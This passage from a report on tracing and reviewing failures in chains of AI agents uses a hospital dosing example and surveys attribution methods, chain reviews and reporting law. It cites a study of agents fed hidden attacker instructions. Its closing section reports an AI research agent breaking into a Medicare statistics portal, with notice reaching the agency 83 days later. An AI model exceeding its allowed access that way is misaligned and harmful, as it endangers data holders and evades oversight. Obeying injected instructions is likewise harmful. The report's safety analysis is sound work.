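| First decision after which a good ending was out of reach | None, because someone could still have phoned the patient |

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses the third rule. The software resamples one decision from the same agent, lets the run continue, and repeats this many times. D2 to D5 would probably come out the same on the same inputs, so only resampling D1 would help. But if the intake agent leaves kidney results out of every chart like this one, resampling D1 changes nothing. The rule then finds no cause, even though the fault is most dangerous when it happens every time.

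In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) applied the fourth rule to 596 failed runs by customer-service agents. Only 66 (11.1%) contained a step that made the goal unreachable. In the rest, the agent gave up while success was still possible, and by convention they labeled the point where it gave up "decisive".

None of these rules settles who was responsible, because they ignore each agent's role and the information available to it. D3 existed to catch wrong doses, but someone at the hospital had decided to show it only the summary. The rules' answer also depends on where the record starts. If it began with that design decision, months before D1, the earliest sufficient correction would be to give the checking agent the chart.

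The rules don't determine what to repair either. Fixing the intake agent would prevent omissions like this one, but a checking agent with the full chart would catch most of the wrong doses they cause and might also catch a mistyped weight.

It is also difficult to define what counts as a correction. In the "ignored result" variation, the dosing agent had the kidney result and disregarded it. An earlier agent could have saved the patient by adding "halve the dose" to its output, so reading the formula literally would attribute the failure to that agent, even though it made no mistake. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by considering only steps that were themselves wrong. Zhang and colleagues had a model propose corrections and asked it for the smallest change that would fix the step without giving away the full solution.

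### When two errors are each enough

Suppose a sixth agent lists the medicines the patient should take at home, and it fails to stop an anti-inflammatory painkiller that also makes bleeding more likely. To keep the example simple, suppose that the bleed is certain once its causes are in place. There are then two possibilities:

| What someone corrects | If either mistake is enough | If it takes both mistakes |
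|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Bleed | Bleed |
| The summary | Bleed | No bleed |
| The painkiller | Bleed | No bleed |
| Both | No bleed | No bleed |

If either mistake alone is enough to cause the bleed, correcting just one doesn't prevent it. By the definition, the chain then has no decisive error, although it contains two serious ones. If the bleed requires both mistakes, correcting either one prevents it, and under the rule the blame falls on whichever agent acted first.

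Shah divides the credit with the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory. It adds the mistakes one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each raises the chance of harm. When harm requires both mistakes, the one added first has no effect and the one added second accounts for the whole increase, so each gets an average of one half. In a simulated failure of this kind, Shah's software gave the two faulty steps 0.44 and 0.45, and a harmless third step about 0.

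However, the Shapley value also gives each mistake a share of one half when either alone is enough to cause the harm, because whichever is added first does all the damage. Correcting one mistake prevents the harm when both are needed, but when either is enough, both must be corrected. A table of corrections and their outcomes is therefore more useful to a hospital than a set of shares.

Canale and Soulis (2026) note in *ReplayRCA* that some failures combine several independent mistakes. They asked 13 AI models to repair 62 failed runs by changing one action in each, and five of the runs were not repaired by any model.

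### Asking a model to read the log

Running every possible correction takes a lot of compute, so most research uses a language model to find the decisive error in the log. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the first standard test, Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs, each labeled with the responsible agent and step. Of these, 126 are short runs by automatically generated teams, averaging about 9 steps, and 58 are long runs by hand-built teams, averaging about 52.

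The models read the log all at once, read it one step at a time, or repeatedly narrowed it to the half that seemed to contain the error. Reading the whole log at once worked better for identifying the agent at fault, and reading smaller portions worked better for identifying the step with the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and only 14.2% for the step.

One obstacle was the shortage of training examples in which the step that caused the failure was marked. Zhang and colleagues produced more than 2,000 in two ways. For a failed run, a model given the right answer proposed a correction at each step in turn, and the software reran the rest until a correction led to success. For a successful run, the software inserted an error into a step and kept the result if the run then failed. They trained a small model on these examples, and without the right answers it found the step in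 37.3% of Who&When's short runs and 20.7% of its long ones. Its feedback also improved the performance of existing agent teams by 4.8% to 14.2%, which is better evidence that the model is useful than its agreement with labels.

According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro, a larger test from 2026, contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting one error into a successful run. Its makers kept a run only if the insertion turned success into failure, so each label identifies an error that changed the outcome. Inserted errors may still be easier to find than natural ones.

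### BLADE: checking how each agent used its input

A link between two decisions does not show whether the later one used its input properly. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, built a method around that gap. It relies on a model called Jev, which gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The method has three stages:

1. *Reconstruct the dependencies.* For each step, Jev judges which earlier step it depends on, repeats, contradicts or repairs, with "none" as an option. The software keeps any link with a probability of at least 0.3.
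2. *Audit selected handoffs.* For each step, the software takes up to two of the likeliest sources, and Jev judges how the step used them. The nine possible verdicts include faithful use, misinterpretation, adoption without verification, passing on an existing error, and repair.
3. *Diagnose the whole run.* Jev receives the task, the full log, the links and the audit findings, and selects the decisive step. Every step remains a candidate, so the final judgment can overrule the audit.

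In one example, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and later agents repeated the mistake. A dependency graph links all these steps in the same way, while the audit can distinguish the agent that made the mistake from those that repeated it.

The discharge chain would be harder to audit. The first stage should link D2 to D1, and D3 to both. But the audit could class D2's use of the summary either as passing on an error or as adopting it without verification, and the second verdict would point towards D2. None of the nine verdicts specifically covers omissions, so the audit would have to treat D1's summary as a misinterpretation of the chart, which it could do only if the log contained the chart.

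Guo and colleagues tested the method on 1,228 failed runs without giving it the right answers. The comparison column shows the same model reading the log all at once:

| Runs | Errors | Step found, log read at once | Step found, BLADE | Agent found, BLADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-built teams | Natural | 24.1% | 31.0% | 58.6% |
| Who&When, generated teams | Natural | 50.0% | 54.0% | 66.7% |
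| Who&When Pro, Magentic-One | Planted | 78.7% | 80.9% | 84.0% |
| Who&When Pro, DyLAN | Planted | 52.6% | 56.6% | 59.2% |
| Who&When Pro, MetaGPT | Planted | 54.3% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| Average of the five | | 52.0% | 57.6% | 66.8% |

BLADE had the best or joint-best step accuracy of eight methods in every row, but all eight used Jev. On the hand-built teams, it found the correct step in 18 of 58 runs, compared with 14 for reading the whole log at once.

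The gap between 31.0% and 80.9% is more striking, because the hand-built teams in Who&When are also based on Magentic-One. Run length explains part of the gap, since accuracy on the planted Magentic-One errors fell to 56.1% in runs with more than seven agent steps. The planted errors probably also stand out more. In 636 of 811 Magentic-One runs, the planted step was the only one that did not match the coordinating agent's notes, though Guo and colleagues removed those notes before testing.

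They also tested the method with parts switched off on four of the five sets. Adding only the dependency links and the task's requirements changed step accuracy by between −0.3 and +3.5 percentage points. Adding the handoff audits raised it by a further 2.4 to 3.4 points on every set. Auditing only the selected handoffs, which were 13% to 23% of the possible ones, gave equal or better accuracy than auditing all of them on three sets.

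An audit finding alone is weak evidence that a decision caused a natural failure. When the audit flagged a decision for misusing its input, that decision was the decisive error 59.5% of the time on the Magentic-One runs but only 11.9% on Who&When. At the lower rate, a hospital that repaired every flagged agent would usually be repairing the wrong one.

### Results since then

Better models account for part of the progress since 2025. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simply asked five recent commercial models for the decisive step. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) selected the steps that appeared to shape the final answer and showed a model mainly those steps, along with the right answer.

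| Source | Short Who&When runs | Long Who&When runs |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| Zheng and colleagues | 42.9–52.4% | 25.0–39.3% |
| Guo and colleagues | 54.0% | 31.0% |
| Luo and colleagues | 52.4–54.8% | 27.6–32.8% |

Deng and colleagues traced how errors spread through a run and found the decisive step in 48.9% to 52.7% of all 184 runs. BLADE's figures, combined in the same way, give about 47%. The models and conditions differ too much for small gaps to be meaningful, but no method finds the step in much more than half of runs.

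Longer runs are harder still. On LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps, Luo and colleagues found the exact step in 21.8% to 23.6% of cases and came within five steps in about a third, without giving the model the right answers. The discharge chain has only five decisions, but the log behind them could contain dozens of steps, since D2 alone might make a dozen calls to set one dose.

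High scores can also be misleading. In the customer-service runs that Naagarajan and Streif studied, the labelled step was usually the last, so a rule that always picked the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time without using any of the run's content. On failures where the software could confirm a decisive step, the same rule did little better than chance. In the discharge chain, it would attribute the failure to the scheduling agent. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule of this kind.

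### The case for rerunning instead of reading

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a failed run's history alone cannot establish what caused the failure, because something in the run may have accompanied the failure without causing it.

Suppose the hospital finds that D1 left out a test result in 30% of the chains that ended in harm and 10% of the others. This difference could arise even if the omissions caused no harm, because very sick patients have long charts, which lead to omissions, and they come to harm more often whatever the summary includes.

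Pakhomov and Nijkamp give an example from 24,000 agent runs in which attackers had hidden instructions in the material the agents read. Among the attacks they could classify, 84.9% of the successful ones arrived through replies from online services. That share alone doesn't show that agents trust such replies too much, because 84.6% of the classified tasks placed the attack there. After adjustment for the type of attack and the behaviour the attacker wanted, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data showed no clear difference in either direction.

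They want anyone who blames something in an agent's history to run an experiment, or to use a method that others have validated with such experiments:

1. Restore the run to its exact state just before the decision.
2. Measure whether the restored run behaves like the original.
3. Change only the part of the history that the explanation names.
4. Let the same agent continue, and compare the result with runs from the same state in which nothing changed.

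They describe four kinds of change, which the hospital could apply to D2:

| Change | Version for the dosing agent | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the history | Add the kidney result to the summary | Does the dose fall? |
| Change the stated source | Label the same summary as a doctor's | Does the agent trust some sources too much? |
| Insert a placebo | Add an irrelevant result of the same length | Would any extra text have changed the dose? |
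| Plant an error | Remove the result from a complete summary | Does the dose rise? |

To avoid overestimating the effect of the kidney result, we also rerun D2 with a placebo, which is an irrelevant result. If D2 lowers the dose in nine of ten reruns with the kidney result and in six of ten with the placebo, most of that change came from something other than the kidney result.

### Identical copies that behaved differently

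The second step, measuring whether the restored run behaves like the original, is easy to skip. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with 24 saved states from a simulated environment in which tools failed at random. They replaced the agent with a fixed program so that no language model could add variation. They then restored each state five times and confirmed that the saved data were identical.

The five copies behaved alike in all 24 cases, but they differed from the original run in 9 cases when 5% of tool calls failed and in 20 cases when 20% did. The saved data did not include the run's position in its stream of random numbers, so every copy started from the beginning of the stream, whereas the original had already used part of it. Once the researchers saved and restored that position, the copies matched the original in all 24 cases.

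Neither comparing copies with one another nor checking only how each run ended would have exposed the fault. The program repeated any failed call, so the final result was the same every time. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such differences would change a language model's decisions, but in a hospital, a failed laboratory look-up might lead an agent to continue without the result.

### Methods that do intervene

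Several methods already change a run and continue it. As Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe them, each lacks part of the evidence they ask for:

| Method | What it does | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| DoVer | Edits a plan or message at a saved step and resumes the run | A measurement of whether the restored run matches the original |
| REFLECT | Inserts a repair message into a recorded conversation and reruns the agent | The same, and an account of how it restores the earlier state |
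| Causal Agent Replay | Keeps the earlier actions, changes one step and repeats the rest many times | The same, and any test beyond two artificial models with known causes |

All three methods still involve more than reading the record. *Dittany* (2026) describes DoVer as a way to test competing explanations of a failure, which a hospital needs when both D1 and D3 appear to be at fault. REFLECT also includes placebo repairs and repairs at the wrong step. Shah's software reports an uncertainty range for each effect instead of a single verdict.

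Canale and Soulis come closer to the full requirement. Their agents do office work for a simulated online shop, where the software can restore any earlier state and confirm that every recorded reply from a tool comes back exactly the same. A model then replaces one action, and the original agent continues five times. The score is

$$\text{success with the new action}-\text{success with the original action replayed}$$

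The subtraction matters because agents sometimes recover by themselves. When the software restarted runs at random steps without changing anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. After subtracting such recoveries, the best of the 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, though no difference between any two models was statistically reliable.

In one of their failed runs, the outcome depended heavily on which step was changed. The agent had worked out a customer's compensation, but its final email was missing or incomplete. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and at least four of five continuations then succeeded, compared with one of five without the change. Three models made the agent look up an order at step 34, and between one and three of five continuations succeeded, compared with none without the change. The last model changed a refund at step 42, which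 made the results worse.

Either the early or the late correction could repair that run, just as a correction at either D1 or D3 could repair the discharge. The late correction was more reliable because the agent had less left to get wrong. Canale and Soulis therefore distinguish an effective repair from the origin of a failure, and they say that explaining why agents fail still requires labels.

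### What a hospital cannot replay

By rerunning D2, the hospital could show that the omission changed the dose, but not whether the patient would have bled on the right dose. That depends on nine days of meals, missed tablets and chance, which no log contains. To judge it, the hospital has only estimates from other patients, such as the 12% and 4% above.

Decisions made by people in the chain are equally hard to replay. A pharmacist who approved a dose last week now knows about the bleed, and that knowledge would affect a second judgment. Another pharmacist could review the original material without knowing the outcome, but that tests what a typical pharmacist would do, which may differ from what the original pharmacist did.

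Replays must also be isolated from live systems, because rerunning D4 could close another stay and rerunning D5 could book a real appointment. Shah leaves real tools with side effects out of scope. A hospital would need simulated versions of its pharmacy, laboratory and booking systems that return what the real systems returned that morning. It could include an outside vendor's agent only if the vendor can restore that agent's state.

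The models may be the hardest part to restore. Many agents depend on a *hosted model*, which runs on the vendor's computers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent a few requests to one such model with the same text and random seed, and none of the four replies they could compare matched the original. All 34 replies matched on a system they controlled. Four replies are too few to estimate a rate, but they show why one rerun proves little. If D2 set the ordinary dose in 10 of 10 reruns with the original summary and in 1 of 10 with the kidney result added, variation between reruns would be unlikely to explain the difference.

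Rerunning a decision can't help once the vendor has replaced the model. By the time someone reviews a nodule missed 18 months earlier, version 1.8 of the dosing agent may no longer exist, and reruns on version 2.3 would show only how version 2.3 behaves. The hospital can ask vendors to keep old versions available as long as it keeps the records, or choose models it can store and run itself. Otherwise, it should run the most important replays within days of an alert and record any later conclusion about the old version as a judgment based on reading the log.

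## Periodic reviews of chains that ended in harm

Reruns can help explain why one patient received a particular dose, but they can't show how many other patients go home on such a dose or which part of the workflow the hospital should repair. To learn this, the hospital needs chain reviews, in which people compare chains that ended in harm with chains that ended well.

Hospitals can build chain reviews on two older practices. At a morbidity and mortality meeting, clinicians from one department discuss recent deaths and complications, often every week or month. In a root cause analysis, a small team spends weeks on a single serious event and looks for the weaknesses in equipment, staffing and procedures behind it. Hospitals can schedule chain reviews regularly, like the meetings, and examine a few chains in as much depth as a root cause analysis.

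*RCA2* (2015), a set of guidelines from the US National Patient Safety Foundation, recommends a team of four to six people, none of whom took part in the event. For the discharge workflow, that could mean a pharmacist, a doctor, a discharge nurse, an engineer who can retrieve and rerun chains, a data analyst and a patient representative. Vendors' engineers can answer questions, but they should leave before the team decides whether their agent has to change.

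The hospital group with 10,000 chains a month, 20 of which end in harm, has enough cases for a monthly meeting. At the same rate, a hospital with 300 chains a month would see about two such cases a quarter, so it might meet quarterly and pool its findings with other hospitals.

### The discharge chain under review

| Step | Day | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Choose chains | 9 | A trigger finds the bleed, and software draws comparison chains at random |
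| Assemble the record | 10 | The engineer retrieves the records for C-2081, chart version 212 and the text each agent received |
| Read with the outcome hidden | 12 | The pharmacist and the doctor separately judge each decision |
| Find contributing steps | 12–25 | The engineer reruns decisions, and the analyst counts how often the same features occur in comparison chains |
| Decide on changes | 25 | The panel meets, chooses repairs and sets a measure of success for each |
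| Check the changes | 115 | The analyst reports on those measures |

For the first reading, the file ends at 11:31 on the day of discharge. The two readers see the chart as it stood when D1 began, and they note whether each decision was reasonable given what the agent had received. They would probably accept D2's dose. They should notice the missing kidney result when they compare the summary with the chart, and they might also object that D3 approved a blood thinner without a kidney result.

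The readers record their judgments before they learn how the case ended, and any later changes to those judgments stay visible. They should also record their judgments before seeing the output of an automated attribution tool, since these tools often select the wrong step.

The files under review should include uneventful chains, mixed in at random. If every chain ended badly, the readers would know that something went wrong even with the ending hidden. The uneventful chains also show how strict the readers are. If they fault D3 in half of those chains too, their criticism of it in this case does little to explain why this patient bled.

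Readers know the outcome during the second reading because the bleed may reveal facts that nobody had at discharge, such as an undiagnosed stomach ulcer, and the panel needs those facts to judge whether the dose contributed. The panel then combines the readers' notes with the reruns. In this case it would probably list D1's omission and D3's restricted access to the chart as contributing causes, but not D2.

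### Judging a decision by its result

A bad outcome is some evidence of a bad decision, but often less than it seems. Suppose every patient had the risks in the earlier example, a 12% chance of a serious bleed on the wrong dose and 4% on the right one, and 2% of patients received the wrong dose. The chance that a patient who bled had received the wrong dose is then

$$\frac{0.02\times 0.12}{0.02\times 0.12+0.98\times 0.04}\approx 5.8\%$$

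The bleed nearly triples the suspicion, from 2% to 5.8%, yet about 94% of bleeds still follow a correct dose.

*Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew. The related *hindsight bias* makes a result seem more predictable than it was. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to rate the care in 21 cases with a bad outcome. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing it from permanent to temporary raised the share by 28 points.

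*Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* describes a 2023 experiment that found the same effect among 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors in Rotterdam. They scored diagnostic decisions in six cases. The versions of each case differed only in the last sentence, which gave the patient's outcome. The average score was 6.26 out of ten when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly, where 5 or below meant insufficient.

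Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, studied the next stage, in which people decide how to respond to an incident. They gave 212 people three invented hospital incidents, each with the findings of an investigation, and varied only how much harm the patient suffered.

| Outcome | Staff responsibility (1–5) | Importance of investigating (1–5) | People choosing a punitive recommendation |
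|---|---|---|---|
| No or low harm | 2.99 | 4.09 | 40 (19%) |
| Severe harm | 3.16 | 4.48 | 41 (19%) |
| Death | 3.25 | 4.73 | 62 (29%) |

Knowing the outcome changed responsibility ratings only slightly, by about a quarter of a point. Ratings from members of the public and clinical safety experts differed by more than three times as much (3.67 against 2.82), so the choice of panel members may affect the verdict more than knowledge of the outcome does. People who had been victims of an incident, or whose close relatives had, also gave higher ratings. This doesn't justify excluding patients from a panel, but members should write down their ratings separately before discussing them.

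Expertise reduced the bias but did not remove it. Among the 41 experts, 10 chose a punitive recommendation after a death and 6 after little or no harm. A difference of four people is weak evidence by itself, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a replication of a 1988 experiment, cites research suggesting that seniority weakens outcome bias.

A panel can replace an agent but not discipline it. If the panel knows about the bleed, D2 is the obvious agent to replace because it set the dose. But after that replacement, the intake agent could still omit the next patient's kidney result.

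The ratings for the importance of investigating also point to a problem, because hospitals that investigate mainly deaths will miss the same error in patients who happened to survive.

### Why bad endings need good ones beside them

Suppose the panel finds that in 14 of the month's 20 harmed chains, the dosing agent worked from a summary in place of the chart. That looks like a cause. But the analyst then checks 200 comparison chains without harm and finds that 130 of them used a summary too. The *odds ratio* compares the odds of using a summary in the two groups:

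$$\frac{14/6}{130/70}\approx 1.26$$

An odds ratio of 1 means no association. Because so few chains ended in harm, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.46 to 3.4. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a halving to a tripling of the odds of harm.

A rarer feature can be much more informative. If 3 of the 20 chains that ended in harm and 4 of the 200 others had a summary that omitted a result that should have changed the dose, the odds ratio is about 8.6, with an interval from roughly 1.8 to 42. A panel that read only the chains that ended in harm would see 14 cases of the more common feature and 3 of the rarer one, and would probably pursue the more common feature, which is less informative.

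Reviewers can't calculate a patient's risk directly from these numbers, because the hospital chose how many comparison chains to include. The 20 chains that ended in harm make up 9% of the 220 chains reviewed, but only 0.2% of all chains. The odds ratio avoids this problem because doubling the number of comparison chains doubles both comparison counts, 130 and 70, and leaves their ratio unchanged. When harm is rare, the odds ratio is also close to the ratio of the risks.

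Comparing harmed and unharmed chains can't reveal a fault that all of them share. If D3 never receives the chart in any discharge, for example, no odds ratio will show the danger. The panel can find such a fault only by reading the workflow's design, replaying cases with a different design, or trying that design on some wards first. A low odds ratio for summaries also doesn't rule out the summary as a cause in a particular case. In the discharge chain, the reruns can still show that the summary changed the dose.

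### Drawing the comparison chains

The hospital should draw the comparison chains at random from the same workflow and weeks, using only patients whose outcomes it knows. Since sicker patients have longer charts and more bleeds, the analyst should also match on or adjust for expected risk. But the hospital shouldn't match on a feature it wants to study. If every comparison chain had the same version of the intake agent as the chain that ended in harm, the analyst could not tell whether one version was more dangerous.

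More comparison chains bring diminishing returns. Using four per harmed chain instead of one narrows the uncertainty in the odds ratio by roughly a fifth, but going from four to ten narrows it by only another 6%. Software can count simple features, such as whether D2 received the chart, in all 200 comparison chains with almost no effort. People might read 40 of them closely, along with the 20 harmed chains. If two readers each spend half an hour on every chain, the reading takes 60 hours a month before the panel meets.

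*Near misses* are chains in which someone caught an error before it caused harm. In the earlier example, pharmacists prevented 12 bad outcomes, and those 12 chains show which safeguard worked and how close each error came to the patient. The panel could read every near miss that might have killed someone and a random sample of the rest.

A random sample of chains that ended without harm already contains some near misses, at their natural rate. Any extra near misses belong in a separate group, because adding them to the comparison chains would make errors look more common than they are among patients who did well. The random sample may also include a success like the one with the mistyped weight, which a search for harm would miss.

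### Choosing repairs that hold

Safety specialists rank repairs by how little they rely on someone remembering to do the right thing. Applied to the discharge chain, the ranking might look like this:

| Repair | Strength | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the intake agent to include kidney results | Weak | Like a reminder to staff, it relies on compliance |
| Add another agent to check doses | Weak | Double checks rank low, and this one might read the same summary |
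| Give D3 the full chart | Medium | It removes the shared blind spot, but D3 can still misread the chart |
| Block any blood thinner that conflicts with the latest kidney result | Strong | The order can't go through until someone resolves the conflict |

Changing an agent's instructions is quick and cheap, so panels will be tempted to change nothing else. Root cause analysis already has this problem. Lea and colleagues write that the overwhelming majority of recommendations after serious incidents are weak, such as reminders, rewritten policies and retraining. *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) reports a somewhat better mixture in 227 analyses from Victoria, Australia, with 8% of recommendations rated strong, 44% medium and 48% weak.

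Participants in the experiment by Lea and colleagues were given a list of eight recommendations, two of them strong, and 29% of their choices were strong. Real investigators also have to think of the repair, pay for it and persuade others to adopt it, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, it would take little effort for a panel to try using a standing list of strong repairs.

There is little evidence that root cause analysis reduces harm. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) examined 302 analyses from eight years at one US academic medical centre. Several types of event happened again despite repeated analyses, and training was the most common type of solution. The study had no similar hospital without analyses for comparison, so it can't show whether more events would have happened without them.

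In *The problem with root cause analysis* (2017), Peerally, Carr and colleagues argue that the method's name encourages people to look for a single cause. They also argue that hospitals study incidents one at a time and seldom learn whether their fixes worked. Lea and colleagues add that an investigation can harm the people involved.

Defenders of root cause analysis mostly blame its poor results on poor execution. The *RCA2* ("root cause analysis and actions") guidelines ask for at least one strong or medium repair, with a way to measure its effect. Some indirect evidence supports doing more analyses. Percarpio and Watts (2013) compared 139 US veterans' hospitals and found more complications after surgery at those that did the fewest analyses. However, well-run hospitals may both do more analyses and perform surgery better.

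A chain review addresses part of the criticism by examining many chains together and scheduling a later check. No trial has yet shown that these reviews reduce harm, so a hospital that adopts them should treat them as a plausible method and measure the results.

### Checking whether the change worked

Outcomes tend to improve after a review even if the repair did nothing, because hospitals act after bad months and the next month is likely to be closer to average. If the group normally has 20 harmful chains a month, it will sometimes have 28 by chance, and a fall back to 20 would make the repair look successful.

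People are easily persuaded by such changes. In *Post Hoc Bias in Treatment Decisions*, Redelmeier and Shafir (2024) gave 1,497 patients and 100 clinicians descriptions of dubious treatments. Participants were more likely to continue a treatment, or to recommend continuing it, if a slight improvement had followed, even though the improvement could have been a coincidence.

Small hospitals have the hardest time. With 300 chains a month and a harm rate of 0.2%, a hospital expects 1.8 harmful chains in three months. The chance of having none, with no improvement at all, is

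$$e^{-1.8}\approx 17\%$$

Counting omissions works better, as it does for rate alerts. At the old rate of 2%, the intake agent would leave out a decisive result in about 18 of those 900 chains. If the analyst found none, the improvement would almost certainly be real. The panel should choose this measure on day 25, before anyone knows which measure will look best.

By day 115, the vendor may have updated the intake agent, so a fall in omissions could be due to the new version rather than the repair. The hospital should record the dates of updates and repairs and, where possible, avoid introducing both in the same week. It should also keep each reviewed case as a test and run it on every new version. If version 3.3 still omits the kidney result from a copy of this patient's chart, the finding about version 3.2 remains urgent.

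### Duties to report

For some events, a legal reporting deadline starts to run before the panel meets. In the EU, Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant. Article 73 requires the provider to report *serious incidents*, a term that covers four kinds of event, including death or serious harm to a person's health (Latham & Watkins, 2025).

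The deadlines in the EU and the United States compare as follows:

| Rule | Who reports | Event | Latest deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider | Serious incident | 15 days |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider | Death | 10 days |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider | Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| US device rules | Manufacturer | Death, serious injury or certain malfunctions | 30 days |
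| US device rules | Manufacturer | Event that needs urgent action to prevent substantial harm to the public | 5 working days |
| US device rules | Hospital | Death or serious injury | 10 working days |

Under the European Commission's *Article 73* text, the 15 days run from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer learns of the incident. If this rule covered the bleed and the 15 days began when the hospital found it on day 9, the report would be due by day 24, one day before the panel meets. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. A vendor that patched the intake agent on day 10 without telling them could break this rule.

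The Commission's draft guidance would also have deployers, such as hospitals, notify the provider within 24 hours, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). If a hospital can't reach the provider, it takes on the provider's reporting duties (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, 2025).

It is unclear how far Articles 72 and 73 apply today. The 2026 amendments postponed the classification and requirements of high-risk systems, but not the chapter containing these two articles. Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page therefore gives a starting date of 2 August 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk" AI systems* entry, both articles have applied since then to AI in medical devices and other products covered by certain EU safety laws. The present duty is hard to enforce, however, because the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, like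 the logging duties, start only in December 2027 or August 2028.

Guidance is also late. The Commission had not published its final guidance on Article 73 by late July, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The amended act gives it until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance on monitoring plans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

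An AI regulator might never receive a report of the bleed. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and physical harm is reported under device law. If the dosing agent counts as a device, its manufacturer would report the bleed that way. The intake agent may not count as a device, even though it made the mistake.

The US rules have the same gap, because they cover only software that is legally a medical device. A hospital must report a death to both the Food and Drug Administration and the manufacturer, but it normally has to report a serious injury only to the manufacturer. The manufacturer of the dosing agent might investigate the bleed and correctly find that its product worked as designed.

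Voluntary reporting could fill part of this gap. AHA's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance* reports that the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, issued guidance with CHAI on 17 September 2025. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, says the guidance recommends that hospitals send blinded reports of AI safety events to an independent organisation, which can share the lessons. Hospitals can use existing channels, such as federally listed Patient Safety Organizations and the Joint Commission's process for "sentinel events", its term for the most serious kinds of patient harm. The Joint Commission already expects a thorough analysis of sentinel events within 45 business days. A blinded report could describe the whole discharge chain, including the handoff that no device report covers, but the hospital does not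 have to send one.

### Notice that came months late

A breach in Australia shows how much time can pass before the countdown to a reporting deadline begins. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) takes the timeline from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach.

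The prime minister disclosed the breach later that month and said no personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the agent reached patient-level records.

A 15-day deadline that started when OpenAI recorded the incident would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before the email. But it would not have covered the 54 days between the breach and that record, because the deadline starts only when someone notices the incident. A vendor with poor monitoring could meet every deadline and still warn a hospital months after the event.

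The notice was also slow to reach the right people after OpenAI sent it. The email went to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of it nine days after it arrived. A hospital can shorten that part of the delay by giving its vendors a named contact for incident notices, with a deputy for nights and weekends.
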